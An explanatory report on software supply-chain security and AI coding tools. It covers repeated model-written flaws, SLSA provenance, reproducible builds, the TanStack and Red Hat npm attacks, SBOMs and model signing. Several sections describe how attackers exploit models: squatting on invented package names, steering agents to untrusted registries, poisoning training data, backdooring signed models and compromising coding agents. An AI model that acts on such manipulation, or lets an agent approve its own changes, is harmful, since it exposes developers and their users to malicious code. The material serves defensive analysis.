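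In Perry's experiment, security experience seemed to make people more cautious. On the database task, participants without it copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their answers, compared with 7% for those with it. One participant received working code for signing messages, added a missing import, wrote tests that confirmed it worked, and submitted it without fixing its security flaw. By contrast, 87% of secure answers involved substantial edits to the assistant's code.

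Sandoval and colleagues traced one memory error through the students' saved drafts. Of the 24 assisted students whose final program contained the error, 17 had first seen it in one of the assistant's suggestions. When a student made the error first, the assistant often repeated it in later suggestions. The students' own code was still about as faulty as the assistant's, since they wrote 60% of the lines in the assisted programs and introduced 63% of the flaws.

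### Could one mistake expose many programs?

In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao argues that because millions of developers use the same models, they will end up with the same bugs, and anyone who finds one pattern can search for it across thousands of repositories. This is a danger to released software only if models repeat their mistakes, developers release the code without fixing it, and attackers can find and exploit the copies.

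Laboratory tests support the idea that models repeat the same security flaws. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues had six models write 1,050 programs, mostly websites, and checked them with automated scanners. When programs by the same model shared a feature, such as a login page, the same flaw recurred 31–51% of the time, depending on the model. Across reworded versions of the same request, it recurred 12–36% of the time.

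The researchers then tried to predict a new website's hidden flaws from the features a visitor could see. They correctly predicted at least one scanner warning for about 70% of the sites, compared with 10–20% for the same number of random guesses. They did not test whether anyone could break in, and a manual check found that 18–26% of the warnings were false alarms. When they used the past flaws of a model that hadn't built the site, their predictions covered about a quarter fewer of the warnings. Each model therefore has its own pattern of flaws, but many flaws seem to be common to several models.

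*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found even more overlap in small automation scripts. Three models received identical requests, and just three of the vulnerabilities appeared in only one model's code. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) suggests that shared flaws come from insecure code in the training data, which is a plausible inference. On the larger tasks in LSCBench, the models differed more in which flaws they avoided.

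Developers may change a model's code before releasing it, so similar model outputs do not guarantee similar programs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) looked for similarity in finished work, using 61,565 entries to programming contests on Kaggle. One example was the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Among entries that set a seed, the share using 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to 91.9% in May 2026. At its earlier rate of growth, the share would have reached only about 56%.

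Burtch found that contestants' code had become more similar in wording, especially in routine parts such as variable names and data loading, while their overall approaches remained as varied as before. He suggests that people still make the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. They probably leave many security decisions to the model too, since users often don't mention them. But Burtch did not study vulnerabilities, and contestants have a reason to make their entries different.

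None of these studies counted how often the same AI-written flaw appears in unrelated released programs. Wang and colleagues report that nearly identical insecure code recurs across projects, but don't say how often. Programs also shared insecure code before code models existed. Perry and colleagues cite research that found code copied from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of Android apps, and nearly all of those copies were vulnerable.

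A flaw that a model writes into many separate programs would be harder to exploit widely than the Log4j flaw, but also harder to repair. Programs that use the same package contain the same code, so one attack may work on many of them. Separately generated programs can differ in their details and in the other protections around the flaw, and an attacker would have to find each one and possibly adapt the attack. Log4j's developers could publish a corrected version for everyone, and users could search their dependency lists for the old one. A mistake written by a model would not appear on those lists, and each project would have to find and fix its own copy.

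## What do signed builds, SLSA and reproducible builds prove?

Before installing the photo tool, a careful user might ask whether its code is safe and whether the file comes from the project. Signatures, provenance and reproducible builds help answer only the second question, and each supports a narrow claim.

### What each tool can show

A digital signature shows that whoever controlled a particular key or identity signed a file, and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show what happened to the file before it was signed. For example, the SolarWinds updates that contained the backdoor had the company's valid signature.

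Provenance shows which source code and which builder produced a file. It usually comes as an attestation, a signed statement about how a piece of software was made or checked. SLSA, the build-security standard, uses the attack on the event-stream package as an example. The attacker published hostile code that was not in the package's public source, and provenance could have exposed the mismatch. However, provenance is only as reliable as the builder.

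A reproducible build gives identical output, bit for bit, whenever anyone repeats it from the same source with the same tools and instructions. If an independent party gets the same file, users know that it came from that source without having to trust the original builder. SolarWinds' source code was clean, so a separate build would have differed from the one with the backdoor, though only someone with access to the company's private code could have done one. But rebuilding XZ Utils from its official release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, while a build from the public repository would have left out the script that activated it.

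A malicious program can have a valid signature, accurate provenance and a reproducible build if the malicious code is in the source.

### One release, step by step

Suppose the photo tool's developer publishes a new version to npm through GitHub Actions.

1. The developer merges the last change. Git gives this exact state of the source code a unique identifier.
2. A workflow, which is a file listing the build pipeline's steps, starts running on one of GitHub's machines and builds the release from that source.
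3. GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token that soon expires. The token states which repository, workflow file and branch or tag the run belongs to.
4. The workflow creates a temporary signing key and shows the token to Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the workflow's identity, and the workflow uses the key to sign an attestation about the package.
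5. Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, a public log that makes later tampering evident.
6. npm publishes the package and its attestation. A user's software can then check that the signature is valid, that the attestation matches the downloaded file, and that the repository and workflow are the expected ones.

In keyless signing, the developer has no long-lived key to store or lose (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*). According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, a provenance attestation includes the repository, commit, workflow details and log entry date.

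The last comparison matters most because anyone can get a valid attestation for a package built from their own repository. A valid signature from an unexpected repository is therefore no reassurance. npm users can check provenance with a separate command, but npm also installs packages that have no provenance.

It is also hard to decide which changes should raise an alarm. Santos-Grueiro looked at 165 packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, across several registries. A rule that required the signer's full identity to stay the same raised an alert for 75.8% of them, largely because the identity includes a branch or tag, which often changes between releases. Leaving the branch or tag out of the comparison reduced the share to 13.9%.

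A new Python lockfile format can record details of each package's attestation, as snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains. If those details disappear when a project updates its dependencies, the reviewer has good reason to investigate.

### Trusted publishing and how many projects use it

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token to control who may upload a package. Once a maintainer has registered a repository and workflow with the package registry, each run of the workflow gets a short-lived token that can publish only that project (PyPI, 2025). This removes the need for the long-lived tokens that the Shai-Hulud worm searched for. According to GitHub, PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, RubyGems in December 2023, and npm and crates.io, Rust's registry, in July 2025.

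A project can use trusted publishing without giving users a provenance record, but registries often combine the two. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default.

npm has since made trusted publishing more flexible. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced in September that one package can have several approved configurations, for instance for stable and test versions. Some maintainers had previously kept a long-lived token for releases that a single configuration couldn't cover. npm also lets maintainers stage a release and approve it with a second login factor before it becomes public. They can now do so only after npm has finished scanning it for malware.

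Adoption figures vary with what researchers count. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing (PyPI, 2025), or about 6% of the registry. These projects are unusually active, since more than 20% of the year's uploads came through trusted publishing. Of all uploads that year, 17% included an attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found provenance information for the latest release of only 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Many packages haven't had a release for years, so their maintainers have had no occasion to add provenance. Among npm packages that release regularly, Santos-Grueiro found it for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones.

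*How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a flaw in npm's trusted publishing, which identified an approved repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. Someone who took over an abandoned name could presumably have published as the original project. Bloom Security, which found the flaw, identified more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with about 10 million downloads in total, so most were probably little used. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

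### SLSA's levels

SLSA grades the protection around a build. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero.

| Build level | What it requires | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, but an attacker can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

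At Level 2, users still have to trust everyone who can influence the project's pipeline, because code that runs during the build may be able to interfere with the provenance. At Level 3, users rely on the build platform to prevent this interference.

Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November, added a Source Track for the code that goes into the build. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels:

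- Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git.
- Level 2 requires a complete history and a tamper-resistant record of how each change came about.
- Level 3 requires the hosting service to enforce the project's own rules continuously, such as a rule that every change must pass its tests.
- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch.

The standard defines a trusted person as a human, so a coding agent can't be one of the two. But a project may exempt a "trusted robot" from review, and one of SLSA's examples is Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies.

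A high SLSA level doesn't mean that a program is well written or that its makers are honest. It also doesn't cover the program's dependencies, so a Build Level 3 package can rely on packages with no provenance. The SLSA project is still developing separate tracks for dependencies and the build environment.

### Can outsiders repeat the build?

Independent rebuilders build published packages again and compare the results with the originals. Rebuilding is easiest where one organisation builds everything, as the Linux distribution Debian does, because it can record the source, tools and instructions for each package. npm and PyPI accept packages that maintainers have already built, so a rebuilder often has to work out how each one was made.

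Solarin and colleagues therefore distinguish reproducible packages from verifiable ones. A package is verifiable only if an outsider can also find enough information to repeat the build. They tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically and counted a match if the code was the same, even if timestamps or descriptive files differed. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are for packages without provenance, and the last is for packages with it. The last two columns are calculated from the rates they report.

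| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matched, of all attempted | Matched, of all attempted with provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% | 53% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% | 75% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% | 72% |
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% | 84% |

Even these figures flatter the registries, because the researchers left out packages that had no link to a public source repository.

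Packages with provenance matched much more often when rebuilt, but the provenance records themselves contributed little. Rebuilding the same packages with the records rather than without them raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points. Projects that adopt provenance probably have more orderly builds to begin with.

Most mismatches had innocent causes. In a close study of 134 packages, 61% of the causes were different versions of build tools, changes the pipeline made to the source, or extra files it generated. For example, the original build of the Python package tidesurf used Cython 3.2.3, but the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different files. In some cases, the provenance listed the wrong commit because the workflow had changed the source after it started, while the record still pointed to the commit that had triggered it.

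Exact matches are rarer still. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried two rebuilding tools on 10,449 releases of popular packages written purely in Python. Macaron built 68.0% of them and Google's OSS Rebuild built 56.5%, but only 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were byte-for-byte identical to the published files. Dietrich and White then used a program that ignores differences it can explain as harmless. Among rebuilds from the same source as the original, it classed 60.2% of macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's as equivalent. This makes rebuilding far more useful, but users then have to trust the program's rules for what counts as harmless.

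Google's OSS Rebuild already publishes attestations for popular packages that it has rebuilt. In a test of 600 packages from npm, PyPI and crates.io, Solarin and colleagues verified 55% with their own system and 26% with OSS Rebuild. OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it officially supports, where its hand-maintained instructions help with complicated builds. Neither system could verify 39% of the packages.

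Builds can also stop being reproducible as old tools and dependencies disappear. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) looked at 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. All had once been reproducible, but the researchers could still build only 83.7% of them. *Lila* (2026) describes a way to monitor such changes for software packaged with Nix, a system designed for repeatable builds. The method collects results from many independent participants, so users don't have to rely on one rebuilder.

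### TanStack: valid provenance on malicious packages

TanStack is a set of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*. The releases had valid attestations because they came from the project's own pipeline.

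The attackers proposed a change to a TanStack repository, and an automated check ran their code with more access than an outsider's code should have. The code planted files in a cache, a store that different pipeline runs share to save time. When the release workflow later loaded those files, the attackers' code took the workflow's identity token and used that, rather than a stolen npm token, to publish.

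The attestations listed the right repository, the right workflow and GitHub's own build machines. A user who compared all three with the expected values would have found no mismatch.

Several reports said that the packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. Responding to the attack, SLSA's maintainers say that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. SLSA's blog had already described it as Level 2 in May 2023. Level 3 requires a platform to stop one build from planting false entries in another's cache and to keep signing secrets inaccessible to builds. The maintainers argue that these protections would have blocked the attack.

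They are probably right about this route, but Level 3 would not have fixed the misconfigured check that let the attackers in. The attackers could have used that access in other ways, such as stealing any publishing credentials they could reach. GitHub's current path to Level 3 also requires projects to use a shared workflow, so users have to trust whoever controls it.

An independent rebuild would not have used the poisoned cache, so it would have produced different files. But about a quarter of completed npm rebuilds differ from the original even when the package has provenance, so a mismatch would have been a reason to investigate but would not have proved an attack.

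Outside researchers noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. The malware had broken TanStack's own tests, and both workflow runs failed, but only after they had published the packages with the stolen identity. SLSA's maintainers suggest an alert whenever a failed run publishes a package. This would have caught the TanStack attack quickly, though a more careful attacker could avoid breaking the tests.

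The malware stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. It also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, within about a minute of the first malicious release. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company replaced the credentials it knew were exposed but missed one. An attacker used it to copy all the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. The copied material included some business contacts' names and email addresses, but the investigation found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

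TanStack admitted it had been careless, because GitHub had warned about this kind of configuration for years, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. The project removed the risky setting and turned off its shared caches. In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard tool for fetching source code to block the most common form of the mistake. A workflow that fetches an outsider's code in another way can still have the same weakness.

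### Red Hat: malicious source in a genuine pipeline

The Red Hat attack came three weeks later and began with the source code. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces it to a malicious extension for a code editor that gave attackers access to a GitHub account. On 29 May they used the account to add malicious code to Red Hat's repositories, and on 1 June malicious versions of 32 packages appeared on npm.

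These versions had valid provenance too, because Red Hat's real pipeline had built them from code in Red Hat's own repositories, as the SANS Internet Storm Center explains. Together, the packages had about 80,000 downloads a week. Red Hat says that none of its products included the malicious versions and that customers did not need to act.

Build Level 3 would not have solved this problem, since even a perfectly isolated platform will build malicious source code. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* cites a finding by the security company Wiz that the attackers' changes bypassed code review. The Source Track is therefore more relevant. Its Level 4 would have required a second person's approval, and users could have rejected releases that lacked a record of this approval. The reviewer would still have had to recognise the malicious code.

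### Has provenance been oversold?

Nine days before the TanStack attack, a Node.js maintainer argued in Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) that many developers treat provenance as proof of safety. Provenance can show who published a package, he writes, but not whether that person was in control of their computer. He considers it "worse than useless" when they weren't, because it makes a malicious package look trustworthy. The attackers behind the axios compromise had tried the same social engineering on him.

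Santos-Grueiro's main example, the axios attack, doesn't fit his argument well. He says provenance would have pointed to the right person, but the malicious versions had no provenance. Still, the attacker controlled the maintainer's npm account and, as Santos-Grueiro points out, could have replaced the project's trusted publisher with another. TanStack and Red Hat are better examples of the danger he describes.

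SLSA's maintainers accept much of this criticism. They write that a signed package is not necessarily trustworthy, and that checking attestations cannot help once an attacker's code is running inside the trusted pipeline. Their 2022 blog post, *SLSA Is No Free Lunch*, made a similar point. They defend provenance as a source of evidence, and say users need rules for deciding when that evidence is good enough. Even Level 2 makes it hard for an impostor to claim that a package came from someone else's repository.

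The two sides disagree more about how useful provenance is in practice than about what it proves. Checking every dependency is a lot of work, and SLSA's maintainers concede that few organisations can do it alone. They propose that trusted verifiers check the evidence and publish signed summaries, which would reduce users' work but require them to trust another party.

Provenance can also help after an attack. According to deps.dev, attestations were useful when attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, in 2024. Two of the malicious versions were published through the project's own workflow, while two later ones were published with an old token and had no attestation. Such a difference can show investigators that they have more than one weakness to fix.

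Santos-Grueiro provides the best evidence of how much a provenance check would catch before installation. He tested an optional setting in pnpm, an alternative to npm's package manager, that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. For the test, he reconstructed the records of 41 malicious releases that the registries had removed, from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The setting flagged 17 of the 41, including both axios versions. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence with the access they already had.

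The rule can't help if a package never had provenance. In a larger set of npm attacks, only 17.5% of the affected packages had provenance or a trusted publisher beforehand, though that figure is uncertain because a few large campaigns account for many of the packages. Attackers published 119 malicious versions, about 3% of the total, through a project's own trusted publisher. This suggests that TanStack-style attacks are still unusual, but they may become more common as more projects stop using long-lived tokens.

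The rule also blocks legitimate software. With pnpm 10, it blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Fourteen of the 16 popular packages were blocked because of a single security fix to semver, a package for comparing version numbers. A maintainer had published the fix by hand for an older series after newer releases had begun to carry provenance. Of the 4,516 public repositories that Santos-Grueiro found using the setting, 37.1% had exempted some releases from it.

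Waiting one day before installing any new release would have been simpler and would have stopped more of the reconstructed attacks. Users would have avoided 36 of the 41 malicious versions, because the registries had removed them by then.

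## Which of these routes can provenance tools catch?

Signatures, provenance and reproducible builds can expose tampering between a project's source code and its users. Most of the routes that code models open don't require such tampering. If a model names the wrong package or writes a flaw into the source code, every later step can still work as intended.

The table rates these tools against five routes. It also rates the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a finished program. "Catches" means a proper check would normally expose the problem before the software reaches its users. "Helps" means the tool would expose some forms of the problem, or at least improve the odds of exposing it. "Misses" means the check would pass despite the problem. The ratings are judgements and assume somebody looks at the results.

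| Route | Signature | Build provenance | Source attestation | Reproducible build | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squatted invented name | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Helps |
| Steered package choice | Helps | Helps | Misses | Helps | Helps |
| Poisoned training data | Misses | Misses | Helps | Misses | Misses |
| Accidental vulnerability | Misses | Misses | Helps | Misses | Helps |
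| Compromised coding tool | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Misses |

No tool receives a rating of "catches" for any of the five routes. The standard is achievable, since some of these tools would have met it against older attacks.

### Three older attacks by the same standard

A reproducible build would have caught the SolarWinds attack because the company's source code was clean. The signature did not reveal it because the attackers inserted their code before signing, as Truesec's *Avoid Supply Chain Attacks Similar to SolarWinds Orion* explains.

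Build provenance would have helped in the XZ Utils attack, because an archive built automatically from the public repository would have lacked Jia Tan's extra script. But Tan, a trusted maintainer, could have put the script in the repository instead, where reviewers would have been more likely to notice it.

According to SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, build provenance would have caught the event-stream attack as it was carried out if users had checked provenance for every dependency.

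A provenance check would have caught the event-stream attack only because the attacker kept the hostile code out of the public source. The attacker controlled flatmap-stream, the dependency that carried the code, and could have published it openly in that package's own repository. The provenance would then have been accurate, and the package would have passed the check. Anyone who registers a package name that a model has invented could also publish hostile code openly and pass.

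### Why an invented name passes

A provenance check compares where a package came from with where it should have come from. This works well against dependency confusion, in which an outsider publishes a package on the public registry under the same name as a company's internal package. SLSA recommends that a company record which repository and builder each of its internal packages should come from, and have its package manager compare every download with that record. The outsider cannot produce provenance at Build Level 2 or above that points to the company's repository, so the installation fails.

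When a model invents a package name, there is no legitimate package to compare the provenance with. Suppose an attacker, rather than a researcher, had claimed react-codeshift. The attacker could have put malicious code in a public repository, built it on GitHub's machines and released it through trusted publishing. The signature would be valid, the provenance would point to the right repository, and an independent rebuild could match bit for bit. A source attestation would not help either, because the attacker sets the repository's rules and could approve changes from a second account.

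SLSA's maintainers described this problem in a 2024 discussion of typosquatting, which listed names "hallucinated" by language models among those an attacker might register. When a developer adds a package for the first time, software cannot determine which package the developer meant. It can only show details of the package it found, which may be the impostor's. The current draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* still lists typosquatting as a threat the standard does not address. It adds that a link to public source code may deter some attackers and help investigators, but the link does not make the check fail.

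Trusting the first source a user sees can help an attacker. If a package first came from the attacker's repository, a tool that records the original source and flags any change would record that repository as the correct one, and later malicious updates from it would match. Users could not treat missing provenance as a warning either, since only a few per cent of packages have provenance for their latest release.

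Invented names that point to a known organisation are a partial exception. Someone who wants huggingface-cli presumably expects it to come from Hugging Face, and Lanyado's test package could not have had provenance from that company's repositories. An agent could therefore decide who should publish a package before checking who did. It should not rely on the model's memory for this, and the project's official website would be a better source. Spira and colleagues found that models often guess the wrong owner for recent projects, so a model that invents a package name might also accept an impostor.

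### When someone steers the choice

Whether provenance tools can catch a steered choice depends on what the attacker steers the agent towards. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, agents often accepted an untrusted registry. If such a registry offers an altered copy of a well-known package, the developer has an expected source to check against. A check of the signer or provenance would fail, and a rebuild from the real source would produce a different file.

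In PromptMink, by contrast, the attackers promoted their own packages, so there was no original to compare them with. A genuine signature on one would have shown users only that the attackers had published it.

Source attestations miss both forms. They record how changes entered a repository, but not whether an agent chose the right repository or received an unaltered copy.

### Flaws that are already in the source

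Suppose a model writes the album search with the SQL injection flaw, and the developer merges it. A perfect build will reproduce the flaw, so signatures, build provenance and reproducible builds will miss it, whether the model learned the pattern from ordinary careless code or from files an attacker planted.

Source attestations help a little. If a project requires a security scan or a second reviewer, users can confirm that nobody skipped that step, but the scanner or reviewer still has to detect the flaw.

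SLSA's draft acknowledges that the standard does not address changes that look harmless but are malicious, reviewers who approve changes without reading them, or two trusted people who conspire. A poisoned suggestion resembles the first case, except that the developer who submits the change doesn't know it is malicious either. Approval without reading may become more common as agents draft more of the pull requests that people review.

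Agents also make it harder to know whether two people reviewed a change. A developer who controls an agent's account as well as their own could submit code from one and approve it from the other. The draft recommends barring automated accounts from contributing and reviewing, or requiring more human reviews when they take part. For code written by an automated account, it suggests review by two people. A project that follows this advice would lose some of the speed that led it to use agents.

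### A compromised coding tool

Provenance tools do better here, but their protection has been uneven in real attacks. In the Amazon Q attack, the hostile code was in the public repository when Amazon built the release, so the signature and build provenance would both have looked right. Proof that a second person had approved the change would have been more useful. In the Cline attack, somebody used a stolen token to publish a release directly. Missing provenance could have exposed that release, but Cline adopted trusted publishing only after the attack, so its users had no reason to expect provenance.

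Signatures help mainly when someone alters a tool after its maker has signed it, which did not happen in either case. Reproducible builds help if the attacker tampers with the tool's build, but they don't detect hostile code in its source.

A compromised tool can also attack the software its user is working on, as happened at Red Hat after a malicious editor extension exposed a developer's GitHub account. The resulting packages had valid provenance, but it contained a warning sign. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, found that the attackers had used short-lived branches, some of which existed for only a second, and had added a release workflow to each under the file name npm expected. npm checks the repository and the workflow's file name but not the branch, unless the project adds a restriction, which Red Hat's projects apparently had not done. The attackers therefore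 did not need to change the protected main branch.

The attestations correctly identified the temporary branches, so a user who accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the packages. SLSA recommends such a check, either by comparing the branch or tag with an expected value or by confirming that the source is in the history of an expected branch. The second option is probably more practical, because Santos-Grueiro got many false alarms from exact comparisons.

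Attackers have continued to publish malicious packages with valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten such versions of one package in August. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another compromised package in September. A rule that accepts any valid attestation would have allowed them all.

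### What a bill of materials adds

An SBOM for the photo tool would list the image package, its exact version and its dependencies. A lockfile contains much of the same information, but it serves the developers who build the program. An SBOM can accompany the finished product, so a customer can find out which packages it contains without seeing the source code.

The inventory is most useful when someone compares it with other information. Matching it against a database of published vulnerabilities can reveal outdated packages with known flaws, which agents sometimes choose. A reviewer may also notice an unfamiliar package name an agent added. That could keep a squatted package out of a release, though its code may already have run on the developer's machine.

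A software bill of materials (SBOM) does not assess the project's own code, and it normally does not record which model wrote that code or which editor extension or coding agent the developer used. If researchers discovered that a particular model had been suggesting a backdoor, the SBOM would not identify the programs that contained the model's suggestions.

Inventories can also be incomplete, for example if a build script downloads an extra library from the web without recording it. SLSA's draft Build Level 4 would require the build platform to ensure that the provenance lists every dependency used during the build. This would cover components that influence the build, but the draft treats packages that a program loads only when it runs as separate products with their own risks.

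Another draft, SLSA's *Dependency Track*, proposes a record for each outside component that an organisation brings into its builds. An SBOM could then point to these records, so that a reader could see how each component got in as well as its name. The draft has three levels:

- Level 1 requires a record for each component, but the record may be unsigned.
- Level 2 requires a controlled route for all components, a check that each file is intact, and signed records. The organisation must also check the publisher's signature if there is one.
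- Level 3 requires the organisation to block other routes and keep its signing key out of reach of any process that has run a component's code.

The draft exists because most open-source projects do not publish SLSA attestations, so an organisation often has to record its own checks. If the organisation accepts a squatted package, even a Level 3 record might only document in detail how that happened. The draft does not prescribe which safety checks to run, and it currently excludes developer tools.

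### Signing models

Model signing applies the same idea to a model's files, which usually include its weights and settings. The signing software calculates a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) for each file and signs a list of the hashes. A user's software checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends doing this after downloading a model and again just before loading it.

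Model signing is already in use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for model signatures, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models, has also integrated the format.

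As with other software, a model's signature can expose a doctored copy on a download site, but not a problem introduced before signing, such as poisoning during training. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's robustness. An attacker can also train a backdoored model and give it a valid signature under a new name, as with a squatted package.

If a company signs a model only when publishing it, an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and the release. CoSAI therefore recommends signing at both points. Most people who use a commercial coding agent cannot check either signature because they never receive the model's files.

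### Inventories of training data

A company could also sign a statement about which data and training process produced a model. CoSAI suggests that users could then reject models trained on sources they do not trust. If someone later discovered that a dataset was poisoned, auditors could trace which models had been trained on it.

A more detailed inventory could prove more. From an entry for a large web archive, investigators could not tell whether the training run included 250 particular poisoned pages. A list of hashes for every document would let them search for exact copies of those pages, though small changes to the text would produce different hashes. Neither kind of list would identify poison nobody had discovered.

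Users would also have to trust the company's account of its data, because a signature makes the company answerable for a false statement but does not prove that the statement is true. CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust a signer less after discovering a false claim.

Training-data inventories are less developed than model signatures. When CoSAI approved its paper in September 2025, OpenSSF's software could sign a model's files, but support for signed provenance was still a goal for later releases. CoSAI treats training-data details as an optional addition to a signature, so a signed model in 2026 may not include them.

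### Labels for AI-written code

The most common label for AI-written code is a line in the commit message that names a coding tool as co-author. Not every tool adds this line, and it is weak evidence of whether AI wrote a particular change.

A developer can delete the line, add it to code they wrote themselves, or paste in a model's answer without mentioning it. Even the named author of a commit is easy to fake, so Proulx relied on GitHub's record of which account had pushed the malicious Red Hat changes. SLSA's Source Level 2 requires a signed record of this kind, based on identities that the hosting service has verified.

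That record is much harder to forge, but it identifies which account submitted the code, not who or what wrote each line. If an agent has its own account, the record can show that the agent submitted the change. But many agents run on a developer's machine and use the developer's account, and then the record shows only the developer.

A label can still be useful if it names the model and its version. If researchers found that one model often left out the same security check, projects could search their history for commits with that model's label and review those first. They could not assume that unlabelled commits were safe, since a lot of AI-written code carries no label.

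### Finding and recalling affected releases

Provenance tools are more useful once someone has found the problem. If a version of the image package turns out to be malicious, a company can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that version. If the problem is a bad commit or a compromised workflow, a project can use provenance records to find the releases built from it. Together, these records let a project withdraw the affected releases and notify only the customers who use them.

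Red Hat used its build and dependency records to confirm that its products were unaffected. It closed the incident on 17 June, 16 days after disclosing it.

Public signing logs also keep evidence that registries remove. npm deleted the malicious Red Hat packages, but Sigstore's log still shows the repository, commit and temporary branch behind them. Version 1.0 of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* already mentioned investigating such incidents as a reason to list build dependencies in provenance, though it required only a best effort to list them.

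These records help less when the harm happens on a developer's machine. An agent might install a squatted package, run it, find that it does not work and remove it before the release. The package could have stolen passwords in the meantime, but the finished program's SBOM would not list it. Investigators would need records from the machine itself.

Attackers also keep any credentials they stole after a release is withdrawn, as Grafana Labs discovered when it overlooked one after the TanStack attack. Since June 2026, GitHub has let enterprise customers revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials at once, but keys for other services still have to be replaced separately.

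SBOMs are also little help in tracing a flaw that a model has written into many unrelated programs, because those programs have no shared component to search for.

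## Which other checks reduce the risk?

Provenance tools cannot establish whether a package is the one a developer needed or whether its code is safe. Other checks address those questions more directly, while the model is writing, when someone installs a package, or when someone reviews the finished change.

### While the model writes

Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the number of Python package names that two open models invented:

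- Retrieval added short descriptions of relevant packages to each request, from a database of 20,000 popular ones.
- Self-refinement asked the model whether the names it had just given were valid, and made it try again up to five times if it said no.
- Fine-tuning retrained the model on 560,000 of the study's earlier answers, after the researchers had removed the invented names.

| Model | No method | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
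|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Self-refinement hardly helped CodeLlama, which tended to classify any package name as valid. Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek Coder's score on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. This may be because the answers in the fine-tuning examples were lists of packages rather than programs.

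Retrieval does not always help. When Djire and colleagues tested it on eight small models, the average rate of invented names fell from 29.7% to 18.1%, but in JavaScript the rate rose for seven of the eight. They suspect a problem with their npm database or its settings. They also tried changing how models choose each word. Always choosing the most likely word reduced the average to 25.6%, but a more elaborate method called DoLa raised the smallest DeepSeek model's rates from 30–49% to 84–91%, depending on the language.

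A newer method, adaptive unlearning, is meant to stop a model from inventing package names without the damage that fine-tuning caused. The model writes code, and a program checks each package name against PyPI. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the model's output close to what it was. When a request stops producing invented names, the model rewords it to test whether they return.

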